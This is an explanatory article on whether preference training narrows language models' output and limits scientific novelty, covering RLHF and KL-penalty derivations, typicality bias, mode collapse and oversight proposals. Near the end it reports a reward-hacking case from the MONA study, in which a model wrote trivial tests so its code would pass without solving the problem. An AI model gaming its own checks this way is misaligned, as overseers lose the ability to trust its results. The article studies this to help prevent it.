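# Whether Aligned AI Systems Can Produce Novel Scientific Ideas

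## What counts as an aligned system and a new scientific idea

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of text. Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic turn these models into assistants, which scientists have begun to ask for hypotheses, proofs and experimental designs. Before release, the companies train each model further to follow instructions, give answers people approve of and refuse harmful requests. Many researchers suspect that this further training pushes models towards conventional answers. If they are right, training AI systems to behave as people want makes them less useful in science, where the conventional answer is usually already known.

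That suspicion conflates two questions. The first, about method, is whether current ways of training narrow what models write. The second, about the goal, is whether a system that reliably did what its overseers wanted would be worse at discovery, however its developers had trained it. The answers could differ, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating evidence on the first question as if it settled the second.

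### How a language model becomes an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers feed the model text and adjust it to predict, piece by piece, what comes next. The result is a base model, which continues text rather than answering it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base model from Meta, completes it with George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a gambling statute and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, a model trained further after pretraining, gives two sentences on Bush and his terms of office and stops. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) explains that a base model treats an instruction as more text to complete.

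Post-training is everything developers do after they have the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers collect good answers to many requests and train the model to imitate them, still one piece of text at a time. Lambert describes this stage as mostly about format.

The next stage is preference training, most commonly known in the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard procedure. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and people rank or compare them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response people would prefer. Finally, the main model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's InstructGPT made the method famous in 2022, when people preferred its answers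 to those of much larger base models. Some newer methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the reward model and train the main model directly on the comparisons.

The reward model's score only roughly measures what people want. A model trained hard enough to maximise it will find answers that score well but that nobody would like. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, a term in the training objective that penalises the model for moving away from a reference model, normally the model as it was before this stage. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that something like this penalty is necessary because maximising the reward alone leads to what they call distribution collapse, in which the model's spread of possible answers degenerates. With the penalty, training works like updating the original model on the evidence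 the reward provides, so some of the original spread survives. How much survives depends on the weight of the penalty and on what the raters reward.

Safety training teaches a model to avoid harmful output, including by refusing requests. It mostly uses the same methods as imitation and preference training, with different examples and different instructions to the raters. Lambert counts it among the early successes of RLHF.

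The newest stage uses verifiable rewards. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) distinguishes it from preference training, which optimizes against a learned judge. Training on verifiable rewards optimizes against a program, such as a unit test for code or an exact-match check on a sum, so nobody's taste enters the reward directly. This requires an automatic check, and *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, keeps a reward model for open-ended answers because no such check covers them. Only some scientific work can be checked automatically. A computer can check a formal proof, but no program today can determine whether a biological hypothesis will hold up, let alone whether it is interesting.

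A finished assistant has usually been through all of these stages, often more than once. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that companies revise their preference data, safety policies and reward models over time. An outsider who finds that a released assistant gives narrower answers than its base model cannot tell from that comparison alone which stage caused the difference.

### Two meanings of "aligned"

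Researchers use "aligned" in two ways. In the first sense, an aligned system pursues what its overseers intend, honestly and within the limits they set. In the second, an "aligned model" is one that has been through preference training, and often safety training too. The second usage is convenient shorthand in technical papers, but using it means assuming that the training worked.

An old case from OpenAI shows that preference training does not guarantee alignment. Researchers there trained a model to summarise forum posts, using a reward model that had learned from human judgements of summary quality. They also produced a version that was, deliberately or not, optimised too far against that reward model. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, a forum post by the writer Janus, reproduces some of that version's summaries. Almost all of them follow one template, with the same misspellings and a good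 deal of swearing, whatever the original post was about. The model had been through plenty of preference training, but it was not doing what anyone at OpenAI intended. By contrast, a model that had only learned to imitate careful human summaries, and that gave an accurate summary whenever asked, would be aligned with its overseers on that task without any preference training.

It is safer to use "aligned" only for systems that do what people intend, and to call preference training by its own name. If preference-trained models give narrower output, that is evidence about one training method. Showing that alignment as a goal has this effect would require a separate argument that every other way of getting a system to do what people intend also narrows its output.

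### New to whom, and worth what

Margaret Boden, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sussex, defines creativity in *Computer Models of Creativity* (2009) as the ability to generate ideas that are both novel and valuable. She distinguishes two kinds of novelty. An idea is psychologically novel if it is new to whoever came up with it, even if others had it before, and historically novel if nobody had it before. Early AI programs produced both kinds. Some rederived scientific laws that people had found centuries earlier, so the laws were new only to the programs. Another designed a three-dimensional silicon chip that won a patent, which requires that the invention not be obvious to a person skilled in the field.

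Only historical novelty, where an idea is new to the world, is of much use to a working scientist. Psychological novelty, where an idea is new to the model, still matters as evidence of whether a model can get beyond its training data. If a model with a knowledge cutoff of 2020 (the date after which no text entered its training data) arrives unaided at something researchers published in 2023, the result adds nothing to scientific knowledge, but the model has done the kind of thing that discovery requires. It is hard to confirm that the idea was new to the model, because the training data is far too large for anyone to read.

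Whether a result counts as a new scientific idea also depends on its value. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years* (2025) points out that it is not very hard to produce a correct new result, for instance by chaining a few known facts together. The difficulty is in producing one that is interesting and important, and what a research community finds important is partly a matter of taste and fashion. Boden similarly argued in *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), an essay for the National Humanities Center, that many disputes about creativity are disagreements about value. She added that value is easier to define in science than in art, since chemists can often describe what they want from a molecule clearly enough for a program to apply the criterion. This helps less with theories, and experts can badly misjudge a good idea. One of Boden's examples is the physician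 Ignaz Semmelweis, whose colleagues reviled him for saying that handwashing would prevent childbed fever.

For the purposes of the AI debate, a novel scientific idea is one that is new to the world, concerns something people in the field have reason to care about, and turns out to be right or at least worth testing. It need not be revolutionary. Boden distinguishes ideas that combine familiar material in an unfamiliar way, ideas that explore an accepted style of thinking, and ideas that transform that style by changing one of its rules. Her example of a transformation is August Kekulé's proposal that benzene is a ring, made when chemists took organic molecules to be open strings of carbon atoms. She observes that most of the historically new work professional scientists do is exploration. A critic who expects AI to produce an idea like Kekulé's is therefore asking for something most scientists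 never achieve.

Benzene also shows why novelty is distinct from diversity, which is how much a set of outputs differ from one another. Suppose that, before Kekulé, a chemist asks two models ten times each for the structure of benzene. One gives ten different open chains, all already in the journals. The other gives the ring every time. The first model's answers are diverse but not new, while the second model's only answer is new and founds a branch of chemistry. Measuring diversity is therefore not the same as measuring novelty. Diversity still matters in practice because good new ideas are rare, nobody knows in advance which they are, and researchers typically find them by trying many and discarding most. A model that keeps returning to one answer is poorly suited to that kind of search, unless the answer happens to be right.

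### Where the worry came from

Mode collapse is when a model concentrates its output on a few answers even though many good ones exist. In *Mysteries of mode collapse*, published on 8 November 2022, Janus, then at the AI research company Conjecture, compared davinci, an OpenAI base model, with text-davinci-002, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. When asked "are bugs real?", the trained model gave nearly the same reply every time, saying that there is no one answer, and it often put more than 99% of its probability on a single choice of next word. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, it strongly favoured 97, while davinci spread its answers fairly evenly with a slight lean towards 42.

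Janus tested whether a user could restore the trained model's variety by turning its randomness back up. A modest increase changed little, and a large one produced gibberish before it produced variety. When Janus edited a reply halfway through, the continuation tended to drift back to the same ending, sometimes word for word. However, the same model produced fairly even random numbers when given a prompt that imitated a Python interpreter, so it had not lost all capacity for variety.

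The post originally attributed mode collapse to RLHF, but Janus later added a correction at the top saying that OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002, the post's main example. According to *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, a reply from March 2023, OpenAI had trained that model to imitate samples that people rated highly. Early experiments in the reply found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in OpenAI's RLHF model, and some cases where RLHF models gave more varied output than base models. The post's observations are still evidence that some post-training narrows output. They are only weak evidence that RLHF in particular does so, although human ratings did determine which samples text-davinci-002 learned to imitate.

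In February 2025 Cole Wyeth, who writes on AI theory, argued in a forum post that language models had made "precisely zero novel connections or insights in any area of science". Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, quoted the claim and asked readers for counterexamples. He offered one he had heard second-hand, in which a chemist stuck on a synthesis got a working fix from a language model and afterwards could not find the idea anywhere online. Readers proposed others, which drew objections. Google's "AI co-scientist" had produced five hypotheses about drug-resistant bacteria, one of which matched a team's unpublished result. The objections were that one of five guesses may well sound right by chance, and that the team had apparently given the system a related finding from their own work. DeepMind's FunSearch had made progress on a known problem in combinatorics, but the language model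 wrote millions of candidate programs inside a larger search that kept the few that worked.

Wyeth's bar was lower than some of his critics supposed. He would count a proof of any open conjecture that nobody had made up for the purpose. Months later, in a discussion of the essay *LLM Daydreaming*, a commenter who is evidently Wyeth still found the examples weak, because models may suggest many ideas and people hear only about the ones that work. The reply was that a single success, lucky or not, disproves a claim that there have been none. That seems logically right, but one lucky case does not help a scientist who needs to know how often a model succeeds before deciding whether to rely on it.

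Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, brought the worry to a wider public in March 2025 with *The Einstein AI model*. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had predicted that AI would compress a century of scientific progress into five to ten years. Wolf expected "a country of yes-men on servers" instead. He wrote that he had been an excellent student but then a mediocre researcher, because he was good at giving the answers his teachers had in mind and bad at doubting what he had learned. He argued that breakthroughs come from people who ask whether everyone is wrong, as Copernicus did, and that AI developers were building "very obedient students". He proposed testing models on discoveries too recent for them to have read about, to see whether they would ask the right questions.

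Wolf's essay mixes several complaints. He said in a June 2025 interview that models "are just trying to predict the most likely thing" (Nolan, 2025, *AI is more likely to create a generation of ‘yes-men on servers’*). That describes a base model at least as well as an assistant, so if prediction is the problem, alignment training did not cause it. His complaint that models are too obedient does concern post-training. But a yes-man that tells users what they want to hear at the cost of accuracy is sycophantic, and it is not aligned in the strict sense because it fails a scientist who wants the truth. Wolf may well have been right about the assistants of early 2025, but he did not show that an honest and obedient system would be unable to tell a physicist that the textbook is wrong.

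Wyeth and Wolf were describing the models of early 2025. Mathematicians have since credited models with new results. For example, later answers to Demski's question list contributions that models made to problems posed by Paul Erdős.

### What different kinds of evidence can settle

A mathematical argument can prove that a training objective concentrates a model's answers under stated assumptions, but someone still has to check whether real raters and real models satisfy them. Controlled experiments can show that one stage of training caused a change, because the experimenter holds the rest fixed, but results on short set tasks may not carry over to research. Working scientists can judge whether a machine-written idea looks promising, though they usually do so before anyone has run the experiment. A literature search can find an earlier source for an idea, but it can never quite rule one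 out, and it doesn't measure the idea's value. Case reports of discoveries are the best evidence against the claim that such discoveries are impossible. They are poor evidence of how often models succeed, since failures mostly go unreported, and they seldom include the same model without its post-training for comparison. Statistics on science at large can reveal effects that no laboratory study would, such as many groups converging on the same topics, but scientists choose whether to use AI tools, so cause is hard to establish. A single discovery by a well-aligned system would show that alignment as a goal is compatible with discovery, provided somebody could first establish that the system was well aligned.

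## Why training on human preferences favours typical answers

In preference training with a KL penalty, an exact formula specifies how often a perfectly trained model would give each answer, based on the reward and the weight of the penalty. The formula shows that if raters mildly prefer familiar answers, training at low penalty weights multiplies that preference many times over. It also predicts a somewhat narrower range of answers when raters have no such preference.

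### The formula behind preference training

For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the model gives the answer $y$, let $\pi_{ref}(y)$ be the same probability under the reference model, and let $r(y)$ be the reward for that answer. Training looks for the $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref})$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's answers. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{ref}(y))$ over those answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities, and it grows as the trained model puts more probability on answers the reference model seldom gives. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

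To find the maximum, write both terms as a single sum over answers:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)}\right]$$

Now define a new distribution $\pi^*(y) = \pi_{ref}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}/Z$, where $Z$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r(y) = \beta\log(\pi^*(y)/\pi_{ref}(y)) + \beta\log Z$. When this replaces $r(y)$ in the sum, the reference model cancels, leaving $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first part does not depend on $\pi$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$ itself:

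$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)\,\exp(r(y)/\beta)$$

The RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* calls this distribution the "reward-tilted reference". It is the reference model's distribution with each probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled. Direct preference optimization starts from the same formula.

### Adding a taste for the familiar

*Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) examines what happens to this optimum if raters have a typicality bias, meaning that they prefer the more familiar of two equally good answers. The paper gives psychological reasons to expect this bias. People tend to like things more after repeated exposure, they judge text to be truer and better when it is easy to process, and they examine a claim less critically when it fits what they already believe.

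They wrote the reward as the sum of what an answer is really worth and a bonus for being typical:

$$r(y) = r_{true}(y) + \alpha\log\pi_{ref}(y)$$

(Their version has a further noise term, which depends only on the prompt and cancels.) The log-probability under a base model stands for typicality, because a base model has learned to give high probability to the kind of text that people usually write. The weight $\alpha$ says how much raters care about it. Substituting this reward into the optimum turns $\exp(r/\beta)$ into $\exp(r_{true}/\beta)$ times $\pi_{ref}^{\alpha/\beta}$, and so

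$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{ref}(y)^{\gamma}\,\exp(r_{true}(y)/\beta), \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

If raters have no bias, $\gamma$ is 1 and the formula reduces to the earlier one. Any positive $\alpha$ makes $\gamma$ larger than 1, and raising probabilities to such a power increases the ratios between them. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer that was three times as likely as another becomes nine times as likely. Among answers of equal true worth, only the bias changes their relative probabilities, which has the same effect as turning down the randomness of the reference model.

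The bias enters as $\alpha$ divided by $\beta$, so it grows as $\beta$ falls, and developers often set $\beta$ low. Collecting more comparisons does not help. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that a reward model that predicts the raters' choices perfectly will also reproduce their bias.

The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that the same model measures typicality and serves as the reference for the KL penalty. In practice, the reference model has usually been through supervised fine-tuning first, so the two factors don't combine into a single power of one model's probabilities, but training still favours typical text.

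### How strong the taste is

To estimate $\alpha$, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers that shared a prompt and a correctness rating. They computed each answer's average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under a base model, then checked how well the difference in this average predicted which answer was rated more helpful.

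Turning that into a value for $\alpha$ requires an assumption about how rewards relate to choices, and they used the Bradley–Terry model, which is standard in RLHF. Under this model, the chance that a rater prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is $1/(1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)})$, so an answer has a 50% chance of being preferred if the rewards are equal and a 73% chance if its reward is higher by 1.

The estimates were 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B Base as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with GLM 4.5 Base, each with a standard error of about 0.07. An answer that was one standard deviation more typical than the other answer in its pair had 42% to 47% higher odds of being judged more helpful. Zhang and colleagues got lower values, 0.46 and 0.49, when they used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for differences in correctness.

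They also ran a rougher check with five other base models on 2,500 pairs from each of four preference datasets. The base models gave the preferred answer the higher probability between 52% and 62% of the time, where chance would be 50%. This is weaker evidence, because they didn't control for the quality of the answers and the preferences in one dataset came from GPT-4. The base models' probabilities may match raters' preferences simply because good answers are generally more predictable text than bad ones.

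A similar doubt applies to the main estimate. Two equally correct answers can differ in how clear or well organised they are, and the clearer one is probably both more helpful and easier for a base model to predict. Some of the measured $\alpha$ may therefore reflect a preference for clear answers rather than typical ones. Length is another possible confounder. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a related likelihood score predicted people's preferences in three datasets. It found weak agreement, which fell to chance or reversed when the answers compared were of similar length.

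These objections could lower $\alpha$, but under the formula it would have to be much smaller to be harmless. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, even an $\alpha$ of 0.1 squares the ratio between the probabilities of any two equally good answers.

### A worked example

Suppose a scientist asks a model to explain an odd result, and three hypotheses have equal merit. The reference model gives them with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. These probabilities and the $\beta$ of 0.1 are invented for illustration, but the $\alpha$ of 0.57 comes from data.

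The exponent $\gamma$ is then 1 + 0.57/0.1, or 6.7. Before training, the most common hypothesis was twice as likely as the second and six times as likely as the rarest. Rescaling raises these ratios to the power $\gamma$, giving $2^{6.7}$, or about 104, and $6^{6.7}$, or about 164,000. The most common hypothesis now has a probability of 99%, the second has just under 1%, and the rarest appears about once in 165,000 answers. A scientist who asked the reference model the same question ten times would have a 65% chance of seeing the rarest hypothesis at least once.

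The rarest hypothesis can still become more likely than the most common one if it is better. The two are equally likely when the rarest hypothesis has a true reward that is higher by $(\alpha+\beta)\ln 6$, or about 1.20. Without the bias, a lead of $\beta\ln 6$, or about 0.18, would be enough. Under the Bradley–Terry model, unbiased raters would prefer the rare hypothesis 54% of the time with a lead of 0.18 and 77% of the time with a lead of 1.20.

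Changing the weight of the KL penalty has two opposite effects:

| β | Exponent γ | Commonest | Second | Rarest | Lead in true reward the rarest needs | Lead needed without the bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.57 | 72% | 24% | 4.3% | 2.81 | 1.79 |
| 0.5 | 2.14 | 80% | 18% | 1.7% | 1.92 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 6.7 | 99% | 1% | 0.0006% | 1.20 | 0.18 |

A heavy penalty preserves variety but also the reference model's tendencies, so a rare idea has to be much better than a common one to overtake it. A light penalty gives quality more weight but removes the variety among equally good answers. If the raters are biased, the lead in quality that a rare idea needs cannot fall below $\alpha\ln 6$, about 1.02 here, whatever the value of $\beta$.

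Using 0.57 in this example is a serious problem because the formula applies $\alpha$ to the log-probability of a whole answer, while Zhang and colleagues estimated it from averages per token. For an answer of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.0057 on the total. The exponent then drops from 6.7 to about 1.06, and the probability of the most common hypothesis rises only from 60% to 61%. The 99% figure therefore holds only if answers are about one token long or if raters' bias has a weight of 0.57 on the total.

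The bias still matters, however. At a $\beta$ of 0.1, training raises the odds in the raters' choices to the tenth power. If those odds are 1.42 for an answer one standard deviation more typical per token, they become a factor of about 33 in the trained model's output. The correction mostly changes which comparisons the bias affects. The effect is large between answers whose wording differs a good deal in predictability, but small between hypotheses that read about equally smoothly.

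If the overseers want the most useful hypothesis, then $r_{true}$ describes what they want, and the typicality term is an error in their ratings. A model that learns this error is, to that extent, less aligned with them. This part of the narrowing is a flaw in using ratings to learn what people want, and it gives no reason to think that an aligned system would be conventional.

### Narrowing without biased raters

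Removing the bias from the ratings would not remove all of the narrowing. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the objective produces it "by construction", whichever algorithm developers use to pursue it. Their argument starts from the same optimum. When one divides the probability of answer $a$ by that of answer $b$, the awkward constant $Z$ drops out:

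$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{ref}(a)}{\pi_{ref}(b)}\,\exp\left(\frac{r(a)-r(b)}{\beta}\right)$$

A small difference in reward between two answers can become a large difference in probability, because the reward difference is divided by $\beta$ and then exponentiated. GX-Chen and colleagues give 0.001 as an example of a low $\beta$. At that setting, if two answers were equally likely before training, a lead of 0.01 in reward makes one about 22,000 times as likely as the other. A reward model will almost never give two different answers exactly the same score, and a gap of 0.01 may be pure noise.

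Noise of this kind makes the output less varied but not necessarily more conventional, because the answer that happens to score highest may be a strange one. OpenAI's over-optimised summariser, for example, converged on a single template full of misspellings and swearing rather than on typical prose.

With equal rewards, the exponential equals 1 and the two answers keep the ratio they had in the reference model. Verifiable rewards often work this way, since a checker may give 1 to every correct answer and 0 to the rest. Suppose a reference model finds the usual proof of a theorem 30% of the time and an unusual proof 0.3% of the time, and otherwise fails. After ideal training with a light penalty, it gives the usual proof 99% of the time and the unusual one 1% of the time. Lowering $\beta$ further removes the remaining failures but leaves the ratio at a hundred to one. No rater's taste entered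 into this, yet almost all the output is the proof the model already favoured. (GX-Chen and colleagues propose a change to the reward, called MARA, that pays good but rare answers enough extra to close the gap.)

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue what looks like the opposite, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. The proof is correct. If the reference model gives every answer some probability, so does the optimum, because multiplying a positive number by an exponential cannot produce zero. But this guarantee is very weak, since even the rarest hypothesis in the worked example, at one answer in 165,000, satisfies it. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a more useful description, in which maximising expected reward creates the pressure to collapse and the KL penalty only opposes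 it, so the result depends on careful tuning.

Training can also narrow a model's answers when raters disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a question with two possible answers, where 51% of raters prefer one and 49% the other. An accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, so a language model that simply maximises the reward will give that answer every time. The paper uses the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences all but vanish from the output. This can occur even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly.

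The KL penalty softens the effect. If the reference model gives both answers equally often, the formula reproduces the raters' 51:49 split when $\beta$ is 1. At 0.1 the split becomes 60:40, and at 0.01 it becomes 98:2. Larger majorities grow faster. With a 70:30 split and a $\beta$ of 0.1, the minority answer is left with about 0.02%. The penalty also carries over any imbalance in the reference model. Xiao and colleagues therefore replaced it with a term that rewards varied output just enough for the output to match the raters' split. In tests on two small models, this reduced the mismatch by 29% and 41%.

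A scientist would not always want a model to match the split among raters. If 30% of raters are wrong about a reaction mechanism, a model that gives their answer 30% of the time is more varied but less useful. For untested hypotheses, though, a 51:49 split may accurately reflect the raters' uncertainty. Training then makes the model consistently propose one of the two ideas, even though raters were nearly indifferent between them.

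Yuan and colleagues argue more generally that if the reference model already reproduces the range of answers people give, any reward that differs between answers will move it away from that range. They tested this by training Qwen and Llama models on answers that people had written and voted on. Some runs gave extra weight to popular answers, some to unpopular answers, and some used the same weights shuffled at random. All of these models gave less probability to unseen human answers than models trained with equal weights did. Raters who preferred unusual answers would therefore also have moved the models away from the full range of what people write.

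The model text-davinci-002 showed mode collapse without RLHF. The way its training data was selected may partly explain this, because it was trained to imitate highly rated samples, and choosing samples by rating gives more weight to the answers people prefer. Imitation alone does not add this weighting. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that supervised fine-tuning can make a model's outputs less or more varied than its training examples, depending on the model and the dataset.

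### How one correct solution crowds out the others

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe how training on verifiable rewards often makes a model more likely to solve a problem at the first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. They attribute this to the usual form of the KL penalty, reverse KL, and to the neglect of alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues doubt that the form matters so much, because in their analysis the main alternative, forward KL, also leads to concentrated output when the penalty is weak and correct answers earn equal rewards.

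GX-Chen's formula cannot explain this loss by itself. The formula describes the optimum, where a reward for correctness raises the probability of every correct answer to a problem, including the rare ones, so repeated attempts should also succeed more often. If they succeed less often, something happens during training that the formula does not describe.

In *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) offer a theory of how training could make a model favour its most common solutions. They treat the solutions a model might write as competing for probability, and use equations from evolutionary game theory to track how those probabilities change during training. The clearest case is STaR, in which the model attempts many problems, a checker keeps the attempts that reach the right answer, and developers train the model on those attempts before repeating the cycle.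 A correct solution that the model already finds often appears in more of the kept attempts, so it gets more training and becomes more common still.

For two correct solutions with probabilities $p_a$ and $p_b$, when all correct solutions together have probability $\rho$, the theory gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{p_a-p_b}{\rho}$$

If these are the only two correct solutions and they start at 60:40, the right-hand side is 0.2. At 90:10 it is 0.8, so the lead is growing four times as fast. A perfect tie would stay a tie, but in practice chance will break it. The model ends up producing only one of the solutions, even though the checker rated both as equally good. This is consistent with GX-Chen and colleagues' result that equally rewarded answers keep their ratio, because their formula describes the end point of training with a KL penalty, while this equation describes the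 path of training with little or none.

Luyten and van der Schaar find the same tendency in an idealised version of GRPO, a common method that scores each attempt against other attempts at the same problem. Direct preference optimization instead pulls the ratios between correct solutions back towards those of the reference model. In an earlier preprint of the paper, by contrast, GRPO changed the ratios only through random drift, and direct preference optimization evened them out. The STaR result is the same in both versions, so it is the safest to rely on.

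Their theory also explains why generic remedies may not work well. Developers sometimes add an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many outputs. The bonus doesn't depend on content, so ten rewordings of one proof earn as much as ten different proofs. It also leaves some probability on wrong solutions. According to the preprint's formula, with a bonus of weight 0.1 and nothing else added, a given wrong solution is about 22,000 times less likely than a given correct one. With a weight of 0.5, it is only about seven times less likely, and most problems have far more wrong solutions than right ones.

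Luyten and van der Schaar propose adding a penalty when a model's correct solutions resemble one another. In mathematics, a program could compare proofs by the lemmas they use. Luyten and van der Schaar prove that training with this penalty and a small entropy bonus settles on a single stable mixture of solutions, assuming the model is flexible enough to represent any mixture. The proof holds for any penalty weight, but they advise keeping the weight modest because a heavy penalty can outweigh the reward for correctness and lead the model to produce wrong solutions again. The usefulness of the mixture also depends on how well similarity is measured, and deciding whether two biological hypotheses are really different can require a biologist.

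### From typical text to typical science

All of these results concern the probability of text, but scientific originality is a property of ideas, and an original idea can be expressed in ordinary prose. For example, "benzene is a ring of carbon atoms" is as plain a sentence as "benzene is a chain of carbon atoms". If raters like typical text mostly for its fluency, a model could learn to write conventional sentences about unconventional ideas.

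A rough calculation supports this, again with invented numbers apart from $\alpha$. Take a 200-token answer that is conventional except at one point, where a claim with a one-in-a-thousand chance under the base model replaces a nearly certain one. This lowers the average log-probability per token by about 0.035. With an $\alpha$ of 0.57, the typicality bias lowers the answer's reward by 0.02, which at a $\beta$ of 0.1 cuts its odds by about a fifth. The claim's thousandfold disadvantage in the base model remains. On these figures, the base model's low probability for the unusual idea is a much larger obstacle than the raters' preference for typical answers, and neither preference training nor a checker that rewards all correct answers equally reduces it.

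The calculation assumes that raters dislike unusual claims no more than unusual phrasing, but they may dislike them much more. The psychological finding that people accept what fits their existing beliefs is about content, and a regression on average log-probability cannot separate content from style. HelpSteer also records how people rated the general helpfulness of an assistant's answers, which differs from how specialists judge research hypotheses. Specialists may be more open to surprising ideas, or they may have their own preference for familiar ones. The value of 0.57 should therefore not be treated as a measurement of how scientists judge ideas.

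The typical answer also depends on the prompt, because every probability in the derivation is conditional on what the user asked. The typical reply to "explain this result" differs from the typical reply to "list explanations that most specialists would dismiss". Zhang and colleagues use this by asking a model for several answers along with their probabilities. They argue that training collapses the model onto the most typical reply to each request, and that the most typical reply to a request for a range of answers is itself a range.

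Finally, a large enough advantage in true reward overcomes the bias. In the worked example, an advantage that unbiased raters would recognise 77% of the time was enough for the rarest hypothesis to draw level, and a larger one would have put it ahead. Training could therefore favour an unusual idea whose merit is obvious once stated, such as a short proof or a molecule that meets a specification. But the merit of most hypotheses is not obvious before anyone has run the experiment. A rater may find several proposals about equally reasonable, in which case typicality decides between them, or may misjudge the better idea altogether. Had Semmelweis's colleagues been rating answers about the cause of childbed fever, they would have scored his below the accepted ones, and training on their ratings would have made it rarer at any value of $\beta$, even though a reward based on deaths in the maternity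 ward would have favoured it.

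## Arguments over whether oversight and discovery conflict

Perhaps Semmelweis's colleagues would just have been bad raters, and the remedy is to find better ones. Some researchers think the problem is more basic, and that any method people use to keep an AI system within bounds will prevent some discoveries. Others think that alignment makes a system better at science, or that it matters little because something else is the main obstacle. These arguments are mostly conceptual, and the few experiments behind them use small tasks and toy worlds. They give a better idea of where a conflict could arise than of how large it would be.

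### Approving what one cannot foresee

In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed agents that take whichever action their overseer would rate most highly. He called them approval-directed, unlike goal-directed agents, which take whichever action they expect to bring about some outcome. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* explains the idea with an agent, Arthur, and a human, Hugh. Hugh does not have to rate every action, because the ratings are hypothetical.

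The proposal has an acknowledged drawback. Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both Arthur and Hugh, so his decisions can be no better than the less able of the two could make. In chess, for example, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good, whereas an ideal program would also play good moves whose point Hugh couldn't see.

One argument that oversight conflicts with discovery is that overseers can reward only what they recognise as good, and some of the best scientific ideas look wrong or pointless to competent people at first. A system trained on approval will therefore not learn to produce those ideas. The argument concerns alignment in the strict sense because the approval is meant to keep the system doing what its overseers intend. Replacing the raters with experts who had no typicality bias would not help if the experts also failed to recognise such ideas at first.

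Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed a training method along similar lines at Google DeepMind. Their target was reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. They were most worried about hacks that take several steps, because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, training favours the action $a_i$ in situation $s_i$ that maximises the reward now plus the expected rewards later:

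$$r(s_i,a_i) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

Here $\gamma$ is a discount on later rewards. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops the sum and puts an overseer's judgement in its place:

$$r^I(s_i,a_i) + r^A(s_i,a_i)$$

The term $r^I$ is the immediate reward. The approval term $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be, made without seeing what happens next. A system trained this way can still follow long plans, but training does not reward it for adopting a plan whose steps only make sense in light of later results.

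MONA was tested in three settings. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem, then wrote code that was rewarded for passing them. The model was also rewarded for writing correct tests, but not for writing thorough ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, and then write code that passed them without solving the problem. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but did better on a separate set of good tests.

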